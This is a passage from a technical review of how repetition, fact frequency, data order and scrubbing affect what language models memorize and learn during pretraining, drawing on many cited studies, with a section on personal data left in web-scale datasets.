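Most of the pretraining experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the best repetition count for a small model can be a poor choice for a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of scarce text with general web text, with the scarce text making up 80% of training. On mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters, but for one with 520 million, 8 passes were better in all twelve paired runs and took half as much training. On legal text, using the count that was best at 80 million parameters would have raised the larger model's loss by 2.5.

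Wang and Kanamori had more success using the results of several small models to pick three candidate counts. They tested this method on two collections, at 200 million and 520 million parameters, and the candidates always included the best of the seven counts they had originally planned to try. The method still requires training the larger model up to three times, which would be very expensive for the largest models.

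Formulas fitted to small models can also break down at larger sizes. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' fit, the most harmful number of replays is almost inversely proportional to model size. Extended far beyond their data, the formula would put that number at about 7 for a model with 8 billion parameters and at 1, meaning no repetition, for a model with about 60 billion. They treat the formula as evidence of a trend and do not use it to predict the most harmful number for very large models.

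The ratio N/U is a better guide to which data calls for caution. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion unique tokens has a ratio of about 0.0005. If Lovelace and colleagues' formula holds at that scale, the penalty for a second epoch would be tiny. Scarce material within such a dataset calls for more caution, because developers may repeat it many times. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that the developers of OLMo 3 capped repetition at 4 to 7 passes for each domain, while those of Phi-4 reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data.

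## How many times must a model see a fact to know it?

Models usually need many exposures to a fact before they can answer questions about it, and varied wording helps. In one set of experiments, models that saw each fact 100 times stored about half as much as models that saw each one 1,000 times. The number of exposures needed also depends on the model's size and the rest of the training data.

Facts need repetition because a model often cannot infer them from other text, and training on it can undo what the model learned from a single exposure. A curator who wants a model to know facts without reciting its training data should therefore repeat the facts in different words instead of repeating the same sentences.

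### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. A program turned these details into six-sentence biographies, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The details were random, so a model could answer reliably only by using what it had learned from the biographies.

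When each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the models memorized the biographies but could answer almost none of the questions. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings did not fix this. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several differently worded biographies or when the sentence order varied.

Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to where the models stored the details. After training on varied biographies, a simple probe could read most of a person's details from the model's internal state at the person's name. After training on fixed ones, the details also depended on the other words in the biography. When wording and order vary, the name is the most reliable cue. But if Varnham's biography always gives her birthplace and birth year before her job, a model can learn to predict "paint chemist" from her name together with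 "born in Leeds in 1962", and a question that contains only her name lacks some of those cues.

Two other changes to the training data helped. Allen-Zhu and Li put the questions about half of the people into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning. The models then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person, although this required four question entries for every biography. They also varied the biographies of only some people, whom they call celebrities, and accuracy rose even for people with a single biography. Varied web pages about famous people may therefore help a model use the only page about an obscure person.

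Wei and colleagues used the Hubble models to test varied wording in more realistic training. They had a language model rewrite each invented biography in several ways and inserted the rewrites, instead of exact copies, into 100 billion tokens of mostly web text. The 8B model trained on exact copies picked the right personal detail nearly every time after 16 copies, provided the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. With only the name, the 8B model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies at high copy counts.

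This is a drawback for privacy, because someone who wants a stranger's details is more likely to know the person's name than the text of a biography. Deduplication based on shared wording also leaves paraphrases in place, which are the copies that best teach a model to answer from a name.

### Learning by rote first

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that rote learning need not prevent generalization, although the fixed biographies seem to support the common view that it does. The researchers drilled pretrained models on invented facts, such as that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross. Every fact had the same form, consisting of the subject, a meaningless token for the relation, and the answer. The models then trained briefly on some of the same facts, phrased as ordinary questions.

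In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters memorized 100 facts about authors. It then made a single pass over 50 of them in one ordinary wording. The last column shows its accuracy on wordings that it had not trained on:

| Passes during rote learning | Recall with the meaningless token | Accuracy on new wordings after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
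| 20 | 100% | 98% |

More rote learning led to better answers, and going from 6 passes to 10 helped even though recall was already perfect. Fine-tuning on one of the 100 facts, with eight passes, gave about 75% accuracy on new wordings. The models could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese after fine-tuning only in English. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

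In the 2023 biography experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people did not enable the model to answer questions about the other 50,000. The form of the facts may explain the difference. In Wu and colleagues' data, only the subject and a token shared by many facts came before the answer, so the model had to link the answer to the subject. A fixed biography contains many other cues that the model can link to the answer. Earlier training may also explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues' models had learned from ordinary text how questions relate to statements, while Allen-Zhu and Li's had trained only on biographies. No experiment has separated these two explanations.

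Generalization here means answering new questions about facts the model has already memorized. Rote learning did not help the models work out facts they had never seen. But the result suggests that a fact a model fails to produce may be easy to bring out, since a few updates on one related example can be enough. Wu and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same method to attach a false and harmful meaning to a memorized fact.

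### Storage after 100 and 1,000 exposures

In a second paper titled *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models store after different numbers of exposures. They counted any text that gave a person's details as an exposure, so 1,000 exposures usually meant 1,000 differently worded biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage in bits. Specifying one person's randomly chosen details takes 47.6 bits. A model that gives all of them with certainty has stored all 47.6, and one with 10 bits of uncertainty left has stored 37.6. The measure excludes the loss on ordinary words such as "received guidance from". Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits for all the people, included a smaller amount for the names, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

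After 1,000 exposures, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of about 4 million people. Fine-tuning tests showed that the models could use most of this knowledge to answer questions. Morris and colleagues found a higher capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, but they measured storage of random token sequences.

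Models that saw 1,000 different versions of each person's biography stored slightly more knowledge than models that saw one version 1,000 times, perhaps because the models that saw only one version also used capacity to memorize its sentence structures.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters, storing 2 bits per parameter, could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But they trained their models on little besides facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than one would expect from the parameter count, because structured knowledge takes up much of a model's capacity and common training methods limit pure memorization.

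The true ceiling could also be higher than 2 bits, because 1,000 exposures may be too few to reach it. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts without error. They gave models up to 40,000 exposures per fact and searched extensively for the best training settings. The width needed (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, from 45 to 49,920 facts.

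This saving is smaller than it may seem, because the models also had a table with a row of parameters for every entity and relation, which grew with the number of facts. For a curator, the number of exposures is the bigger obstacle, since few facts except the most famous could appear 40,000 times in varied text.

### Competition from other text

Facts in real training data appear among a great deal of unrelated text. In the 2024 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by making only an eighth of the training tokens useful biographies. The other seven-eighths were biographies drawn from 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared at all or appeared only once. They call this material junk, because a model has almost no chance of learning it. The table compares how much the models stored about the useful people with how much they stored after 100 exposures without junk:

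| Other seven-eighths of the data | Exposures per useful person | Storage compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| Junk | 100 | 1/20 |
| Junk | 300 | 1/3 |
| Junk | 600 | 2/3 |
| Junk | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Junk, with a label on useful text | 100 | 1/2 |
| Junk, with a label on useful text | 300 | the same |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | the same |

With junk in the data, models learned less from 1,000 exposures to a fact than from 100 without it. The stream of new details in the junk caused the harm, since the same amount of highly repetitive text did none. Allen-Zhu and Li labeled each useful biography with a special token at the start, which they compare to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia. Nothing in training marked the labeled text as valuable, but the label let the models treat it differently from the junk. A curator can easily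 add source names to a dataset without removing anything.

Dilution made the Hubble models less likely to reproduce private passages, and here it made models worse at learning useful facts. Adding web text to a dataset will probably have both effects.

A model may learn almost none of the facts in a dataset that makes up too small a share of its training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports experiments that mixed invented biographies with web text in varying proportions. For a model of a given size, accuracy on the biographies stayed at zero as their share rose, then improved quickly once the share passed a threshold. When the share was fixed and model size increased, accuracy again stayed at zero up to some size, then climbed rapidly to over 60%. Below the threshold, longer training barely helped, although it showed the model every biography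 more times.

The paper attributes this to how training divides a model's limited capacity. As an invented example, suppose a fact takes 10 bits to store and comes up once in every million documents. Storing it saves 10 bits of loss per million documents, or 1 bit for each bit of capacity. If each bit of capacity could instead save 2 bits over the same documents by capturing patterns in the web text, leaving the fact out gives the lowest overall loss. Storing the fact reduces loss more if it comes up more than twice as often, or if the model is large enough that it has only much weaker web patterns left to learn.

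The change is abrupt because all the biographies were equally frequent and so crossed the threshold together. Real facts differ widely in frequency, so they would cross it one after another, and average recall would rise smoothly even if each fact had a sharp threshold.

These thresholds matter because factual sources are a small part of most datasets. Wikipedia, for example, supplied less than 0.1% of the pretraining tokens for OLMo 2, a family of openly documented models, according to the paper. One of the paper's remedies is to drop some factual documents at random so that the rest can appear more often within the same share of the data. Another is to add short restatements that express the facts in fewer tokens.

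### Training on fewer facts

In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) develop a more selective way to drop facts. They show that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model answers fewer questions correctly than it could have if it had stored some facts completely and ignored the rest.

The loss function suggests how this can happen. Suppose each fact has 1,024 equally likely answers, so that storing it takes 10 bits, and a model with room for 10,000 bits trains on 2,000 such facts. It could use its capacity in two ways:

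| | Stores half the facts completely | Stores half the information about every fact |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per fact | 10 for 1,000 facts, 0 for the others | 5 for all 2,000 |
| Possible answers left | 1 or 1,024 | 32 |
| Average loss per fact | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| Facts answered correctly | about 1,000 | about 60 |

The average loss is the same in both columns, so training does not favor the first, even though it produces 16 times as many correct answers. Xu and colleagues prove that when the memory per random fact is limited, requiring more confidence before a model accepts a statement cannot eliminate false positives without also rejecting nearly all the true facts.

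Ye and colleagues found that accuracy falls further below capacity when some facts are much more common than others, as they are in real text. The model then sees a few common facts far more often than it needs to, and many rare ones too seldom to learn them.

Their method changes the training data in two ways, using only the model's own training loss as a guide:

- **Pruning** limits the number of facts, by skipping those that take up capacity without becoming learnable.
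- **Flattening** makes the frequencies of the remaining facts more equal, by giving more weight to rarer facts that the model can still learn.

Ye and colleagues' selection method raised accuracy to the capacity limit on partly synthetic datasets of facts that were hard to guess. They also pretrained language models from scratch on a Wikipedia collection with annotated facts. With the selection method, a model with 110 million parameters memorized 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as it did with standard training. It matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset, and its general language abilities did not suffer.

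The comparison with the larger model also shows that standard training was inefficient. The selection method raised the small model's total by only 30%, yet that was enough to match a model more than ten times larger trained on the full data. The larger model had therefore learned only about 30% more facts than the small one did under standard training. If capacity grows in proportion to parameters, the larger model probably used little of its capacity for facts. With better-chosen data or more training, it might again have learned more than the small model.

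Pruning can also leave out facts that someone may need, and the total number of facts learned does not show this loss. Feldman's long-tail theory favors memorizing rare examples, but it does not account for the storage they require. A small model cannot memorize them all, and the choice of training data affects which ones it leaves out.

### Frequency and recall in real data

Outside synthetic experiments, nobody knows exactly how often a model has seen a fact. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) estimates it by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such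 documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

These counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand, and only a third contained enough information to answer the question. The program also missed some relevant documents, and a trivia question may contain clues that help a model guess. So the 25% figure doesn't mean that 10 exposures are enough to learn a quarter of all facts.

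Rare facts might also be harder for other reasons, so Kandpal and colleagues ran two checks. People who answered a similar set of questions with the source text in front of them did best on the rarest facts, which suggests that those questions were not inherently harder. The researchers also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model after deleting every matching document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training data. Accuracy dropped considerably on questions that had had many matching documents but changed little on those with few, most of which the model had already got wrong.

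Collecting more web text is unlikely to fix this, because different collections cover the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five datasets and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the datasets. Larger models did better on rare facts, but extending the trend for BLOOM implied that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on them. That projection is based on a single family of models from 2022. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of later work, reports that failures persist on rare, specialized, cultural and time-dependent facts, even though average performance has improved.

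Two studies from 2026 try to predict recall from the training data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, improve on simple counts by considering how distinctive a connection is:

I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log₂[P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

P(s) and P(o) are the shares of documents that mention the subject and the answer, and P(s, o) is the share that mention both. Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 1,000 mention Leeds. If Varnham appears in 10 documents and 8 of them mention Leeds, the logarithm is about 9.6. If a celebrity appears in 1,000 documents and 8 of them mention Leeds, it is 3. The measure is higher for Varnham, even though both people appear with Leeds in 8 documents, because most documents that mention the celebrity don't mention Leeds.

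Jiang and colleagues then adjust the measure for model size. They tested it on 12,671 facts and 24 models, asking about each fact in 20 wordings. For models with more than a billion parameters, the adjusted measure explained over 70% of the variation in accuracy, more than document counts did. They also report diminishing returns from larger models and more data, which they see as evidence that models can retain only so many facts through pretraining alone. But their formula assumes that the benefit of extra parameters levels off, so its good fit is only weak evidence of such a limit.

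Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list 10 scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some covered by millions of publications and others by fewer than 50. A program checked the titles, authors, years and other details against databases and gave each reference a score from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted the results with

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

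where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other symbols are fitted constants. Model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation among 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within each family.

In three of the families, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24, while a tenfold increase in publications on a topic raised it by about 0.08. The second figure probably understates the value of repeating a fact, because new publications mostly add new facts rather than repeat old ones. A topic with ten times as many papers therefore does not give a model ten times as many exposures to each fact.

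## Does the order of the training data affect what a model keeps?

A language model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appeared late in training than one that appeared only early on. The best evidence comes from models with 1 billion parameters, and the effect depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a model's parameters. Order also affects generalization. Developers often save their best data for late in training, and experiments support this, although the very end can be too late. Sorting text from easy to hard has helped much less.

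### Why position can matter

Suppose training takes ten weeks and Odile Varnham's biography appears only in the first week. Later updates on other text will undo some of what the model learned about her. The model may also have learned little from the biography when it saw it. *Position* suggests that a model early in training may lack the internal structure to encode a passage word for word.

The learning rate has the opposite effect. After a short warm-up, it usually falls for the rest of training, so an update in the second week changes the model much more than one in the tenth. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether models retain early or late text better.

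### Hubble's timing runs

Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B Hubble models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the same passages as before but only during part of training. For two models, this was the first or second half; for the other four, it was one of the quarters. The model that received the passages only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. The one that received them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that received them throughout.

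They also tested the models every 2,000 updates, using text with 256 copies. In all four quarter-length runs, memorization rose while the model was training on the copies, peaked once it had trained on them all, and then declined.

The comparison with evenly spread copies mixes the effects of timing and spacing. Fitting 256 copies into a quarter of training puts one about every 47 updates instead of every 188, so the last-quarter model's copies came closer together as well as later. But the first-quarter model's copies were just as close together, so spacing can't explain the difference between the first-quarter and last-quarter models.

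According to *Position*, the developers of Pythia predicted that models would memorize text seen later in training more often. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but two later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction.

### The role of the learning rate

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) found that the text models retained best came late in training, but often before the end. They took finished models and computed their loss on each batch of training data, in the order the models had seen it. Because the batches were random samples of the same data, lower loss in one part of the curve shows that the model retained text from that part of training better. They produced 600 of these curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. On early batches, the finished models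 often did little better than on text they had never seen.

Part of the explanation lies in AdamW, the usual training algorithm. At each step it shrinks every parameter slightly (weight decay) and then adds an update. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates:

weight of update i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × (1 − η_{i+2} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i, λ is the strength of weight decay, and T is the total number of steps. A higher learning rate makes an update contribute more, and weight decay shrinks that contribution slightly at every later step.

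The Hubble timing runs used 48,000 steps, a λ of 0.1, and a learning rate that fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004. With these values, an update from the middle of the last quarter has about a third of the weight of one from the middle of the first. If this difference alone determined what the model kept, the first-quarter passages would have lasted better. They did not, so early updates must lose their effect in some other way.

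Bergsma and colleagues attribute the loss to drift. An update lowers the loss on a passage given the parameters at that moment, but as the rest of the network changes, the same adjustment stops helping. They model this by multiplying in the fraction of training completed, t:

predicted retention = √c(t) × t^m

where c(t) is the weight from the first formula and m is a fitted exponent. The middle of the last quarter comes seven times later in training than the middle of the first, so even a small m is enough to reverse the ranking in Hubble. They estimated how m varies using their smallest models, and the predicted curves then matched those of larger models closely (a correlation of about 0.98).

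The dip also became shallower in models trained on more tokens per parameter. With enough data, a model may retain early and late text to almost the same degree.

### Separating learning from forgetting

A model may fail to recite a passage because it never learned the passage or because it learned it and later forgot it. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell these cases apart in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* and applied it to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

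An update usually changes the loss on a given passage a little. That change is a sum of contributions from each text in the batch, from weight decay, and from momentum carried over from earlier updates. Each contribution has three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size × alignment)

- **Sensitivity** is how strongly the passage's loss reacts to changes in the parameters.
- **Size** is how far this part of the update moves the parameters.
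- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and compares the direction of that movement with the direction that lowers the passage's loss fastest.

Positive alignment lowers the loss and negative alignment raises it. For Varnham's biography, learning is the biography's contribution when it is in the batch, and forgetting is the damage from other texts and weight decay.

Eichin and colleagues compared groups of 32 passages, counting a passage as memorized if the final model could produce 32 tokens of it from the 32 before. The results for the 1-billion-parameter model were:

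| Passages | Copies in training | Alignment with their own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized, frequent | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative, and falling until the end |
| Memorized, rare | 5 or fewer | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Not memorized (two groups) | Either | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Training on other text and weight decay both kept weakening the model's memory of the frequent passages, though less so in larger models. Each new copy strengthened that memory again. This fits Hubble's timing runs, where memorization declined as soon as the copies stopped. The rare passages seem not to need new copies to stay memorized, because updates on other text hardly affect them.

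The rare passages may have been this stable partly because they were predictable. After 1,000 updates, less than 1% of training, their loss was already lower than that of similar passages the model never memorized. If copies were spread evenly, no more than about one in 20 of the rare passages had appeared by then, so most of them must have been easier for the model to predict before it saw them. Ordinary training would then tend to preserve its ability to complete them. The comparison also can't show how often the model memorizes a rare passage and later forgets it, because such a passage would count as "not memorized".

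The method also relies on simulated updates. Eichin and colleagues did not have the real ones, so they added the passages to a batch of training data at each saved checkpoint and calculated what the update would have been. They had to estimate part of the optimizer's state and leave out momentum. The results therefore estimate how a passage would fare at each stage, but do not show what happened to one that appeared only early or only late.

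Some of their other tests support the method. After 10,000 updates, a simple classifier using these measurements and the loss predicted with 90.6% accuracy which passages the final model would memorize, compared with 84.4% using the loss alone. Zeroing a tiny share of the parameters, chosen by how much they had contributed to learning the passages, stopped almost all recitation and only modestly affected the loss on other text.

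### Evidence that favors early text

*Apertus* (2025), which documents a family of open multilingual models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes a possible primacy effect. The models seemed to memorize passages from the first 9 trillion tokens of training better than passages from the next 3 trillion. However, both models' memorization scores were at baseline, so there was hardly any memorization to compare.

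Several differences from Hubble could explain the result, if it is real:

- **The loss function.** Apertus was trained with a loss that skips some tokens in order to prevent recitation. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports how strong this effect can be. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on a measure of overlap with most test passages, while models trained with such a loss stayed below 0.4.
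- **The amount of data.** After 12 trillion tokens, the smaller Apertus model had seen 1,500 tokens per parameter, while the models in Hubble's timing runs saw fewer than 100. Bergsma and colleagues' curves suggest that position matters less with so much data.
- **Model size.** Both Apertus models are much larger than the 1B Hubble models, and Eichin and colleagues found less forgetting in larger models.

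These differences could explain why Apertus showed no advantage for late text, but not why early text would have one. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Hubble is the stronger evidence because Wei and colleagues controlled when the passages appeared in each model's training and found that the timing made a large difference.

*Position* reports, citing Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), that models absorb text most readily when they are 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. By then a model may have learned enough language to encode exact wording while still having the capacity to store it. How readily it absorbs a text may also depend on the other data competing for that capacity.

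This is compatible with Hubble, because a model can memorize a passage and later lose it. The 10% to 20% range lies within the first quarter of training, and Hubble's first-quarter model did memorize the passages before losing them. It's unclear how firm the finding is, though, since *Position* cites the same work as evidence that later checkpoints memorize more readily.

### Saving the best data for late in training

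If a model gradually forgets text it saw early in training, it makes sense to show it the most useful data late. Many developers save this data for a final stage, when the learning rate is close to zero.

Bergsma and colleagues tested when in training a model should see a mixture of text rich in code. They trained models with 610 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of this mixture and 45 billion tokens of general text. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten models and put the mixture in a different tenth of training each time. The model that saw the mixture where the retention curve was lowest always did best on new code. These models also did better than ones that saw the code evenly mixed with the other text.

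Good data sometimes helped more when it came before the end of training. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its maximum after 70% of training. The code mixture helped more just before the drop than after it, because the later updates were too small for the model to learn much from any particular text. The ordinary training loss fell quickly after the drop, so a rapid fall in loss doesn't always mark the best time for good data.

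The same reasoning may explain a result from Llama 3. Its developers ended training on the training questions from two mathematics tests, which improved the 8-billion-parameter model a lot but not the 405-billion-parameter model. Bergsma and colleagues calculated that the larger model's final stage lasted only about three updates, with a learning rate that was already tiny and falling to zero. They also found that two published recipes introduced their best data, for the last 40% of training in one and the last 5.7% in the other, at points that matched the dips predicted for their schedules. These explanations came after the results were known, so they are weaker evidence than the placement experiments.

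In a larger test, the researchers continued training a finished 3.9-billion-parameter model on 18 billion more tokens, including a 1.3-billion-token block with extra mathematics. Putting the block in the middle gave better results on new mathematical text than putting it at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. The gains were small, and at the highest learning rate the model ended up worse than before the extra training.

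Late in training, when a model learns most from good data, it is probably also most likely to memorize the wording. Developers who put books or reference works in the final stage and want to prevent recitation should therefore be especially careful to remove duplicates from them and limit the number of epochs.

### Curricula

A curriculum arranges training examples in a deliberate order, often from easy to difficult. The idea has a long history, but its benefits have been modest. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Wu and colleagues that ran thousands of ordering experiments and found only marginal benefits when models trained to completion on clean data.

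Results for language models are similar. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three curricula based on linguistic measures of difficulty, using Pythia models. All the models went through the same sequence of learning phases, and the curricula changed only how long each phase lasted and what text was used in it. Small models trained more stably with a curriculum than with random order, but the difference was smaller in larger models. Sorting by difficulty also changed which sources the text came from at each stage, so the experiment can't separate the effects of difficulty and subject matter.

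A curriculum based on human ideas of difficulty might be the wrong one. But finding a better order by trial and error is impractical, since even ten batches can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, propose training once and estimating the results of other orders. They save the model at every step and calculate how it would have responded to each of the other batches at that point. They then use calculus to correct for the difference between the saved model and the one the new order would have produced.

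This method takes on the order of T² gradient calculations for T batches, compared with T for a single training run. Ten batches would take about 100, and the 48,000 updates in a Hubble timing run would take about 2.3 billion, as many as in 48,000 complete runs. The method is therefore better suited to ordering a few large blocks of data than individual batches in pretraining.

### An order that removed the grokking delay

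Order can have a much larger effect when a model sees the same examples many times. LeDoux trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, a task in which grokking (a long delay between memorizing and generalizing) is common. Every network saw the same examples, which covered 0.3% of the possible inputs, the same number of times. Only the order differed:

| Order of examples | Result on unseen inputs |
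|---|---|
| Reshuffled every epoch | 0.30% correct after 5,000 epochs |
| Two orders that stayed the same in every epoch | 99.5% correct after 487 and 659 epochs |
| An order designed to work against the task | No learning |

One of the successful orders was deliberately structured, but the other was a random order that LeDoux kept fixed. Both led the network toward the general rule from the start, without the long period of memorization.

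LeDoux's explanation is that each update changes the starting point for the next, so neighboring examples interact. These interactions can add up if the order stays fixed, but if it changes every epoch, they point in random directions and mostly cancel. Over 10,000 steps of equal size, random effects would add up to about 100 times a single step (the square root of 10,000), while consistent ones could reach 10,000 times.

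This result is unlikely to transfer directly to pretraining. The task follows one exact rule, and the successful networks were trained on the examples hundreds of times, while in pretraining a fixed order has little chance to repeat. The result is more relevant to fine-tuning with many epochs, though LeDoux's experiment did not involve language. The result also raises a security concern, because someone could influence what a model learns by reordering its data, and checking individual examples would not reveal the reordering.

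### Should sensitive text come first?

Based on the timing runs, Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training. This takes very little compute, but it has several limits.

A developer who can identify sensitive text well enough to move it earlier in training can usually delete it instead, so moving it is mainly useful when the text also contains something the model should learn. But in the experiment, early placement reduced memorization of personal details and trivia answers as well as exact wording. The model would therefore probably lose many of the useful facts too, while keeping more general lessons that later text reinforces.

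The text must also stay out of the rest of training. A near-duplicate in the last quarter could restore much of what the model had forgotten, so developers would need to find altered copies before relying on order. Releasing intermediate checkpoints is risky too. In the first-quarter run, memorization peaked about a quarter of the way through training, and anyone with a checkpoint from that point could extract passages that the final model no longer reproduces.

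It's uncertain how well the advice applies to larger models. All six timing runs used 1B models, and 75 billion tokens of other text followed the first-quarter passages. Larger models forget less, but commercial training runs also include far more text, which gives models more opportunity to forget.

The timing runs also leave open whether further training can bring back forgotten text. Wei and colleagues tested the models without fine-tuning them, and they describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized. Other experiments give reason for caution about treating forgotten text as permanently lost. In Sheikh's work on reasoning and Wu and colleagues' work on rote learning, a little fine-tuning brought out abilities or facts that a model had seemed to lack, although neither experiment tested passages that a model had forgotten during pretraining.

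The Hubble models are public, so researchers could test this directly. They could take the first-quarter model and one that was never trained on the passages, fine-tune both on a few copies of the passages, and count how many exposures each needs to reproduce them. If the first-quarter model needs fewer, it has retained some trace of the passages. Without such a test, developers who plan to release a model's parameters should not treat early placement as a substitute for deletion.

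## Can curation keep private or copyrighted text out of a model?

Curators can keep much private and copyrighted text out of a model, but not all of it. Automatic tools miss many personal details, and excerpts from famous books appear on so many websites that deleting the books still leaves copies of the excerpts. Two changes to training can reduce the remaining risk. Goldfish loss makes it hard for a model to recite long passages. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a model can learn from any one piece of text, but it makes models considerably less accurate.

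### How scrubbing works

Scrubbing means finding personal details in training text and masking or deleting them. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, looks for fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address, and uses a trained model to recognize the names of people and places. It replaces each detail it finds with a label for its type. The start of Odile Varnham's biography would become something like this:

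> PERSON was born in LOCATION in DATE. She worked as a paint chemist in LOCATION before she took up beekeeping.

Even if the tool finds every name, place and date, a reader may still recognize a beekeeper they know if the text says she used to be a paint chemist.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested Presidio on medical and legal conversations to which they had added invented personal details. The results were almost identical for the two datasets:

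| Type of detail | Share of real details that Presidio masked | Share of masked items that were real details |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Name | 100% | 69% |
| Location | 62% | 56% |
| Date or time | 100% | 13% |

Presidio found nearly all personal information with a regular format, but it missed 38% of locations, which can take many forms, from a city to a full street address. It also masked a lot of harmless text. Most of the items it flagged as personal dates were other numbers, such as medication quantities.

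### Personal data in CommonPool

Even a low error rate leaves a great deal of personal data in a dataset collected from the web. CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, collected using Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied Hubble's training text. To protect privacy, its developers ran an automatic face detector on the images, and their download program blurs the faces it found. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined a random 0.1% of the collection and found credit cards, driver's licenses, passports and social security numbers.

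They also searched for résumés by finding images that contained words such as "resume", discarding fake and illegible documents, and looking up the people named in the rest online. They matched 168 résumés to real people, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the whole collection. The true number is probably higher, because the keyword search missed some résumés and not everyone has a public profile. Some résumés gave a person's disability status or the birth dates of their children.

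To check the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images. It detected a face in 1,445 images where the first detector had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of them. That rate implies that the first detector missed every human face in 100 to 119 million CommonPool images. Most of these faces were small, but some were clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

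These figures are for face blurring, so they don't show how much personal data a text scrubber would leave behind. But Hong and colleagues also used Presidio to search the captions and the text inside images. It flagged so many random strings of digits as identity or account numbers that they had to check its matches by hand, which nobody could do for all 12.8 billion images.

Personal data can also be in places that a scrubber does not check. Some photographs in CommonPool had the owner's full name and exact coordinates in the hidden data that cameras attach to image files. Asking people to remove their own data doesn't solve the problem, since most don't know it is in the dataset, and deleting the original may not be enough. Hong and colleagues traced one military document containing a person's social security number to a social media account in that person's name. CommonPool's copy came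 from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

### What scrubbing does to usefulness

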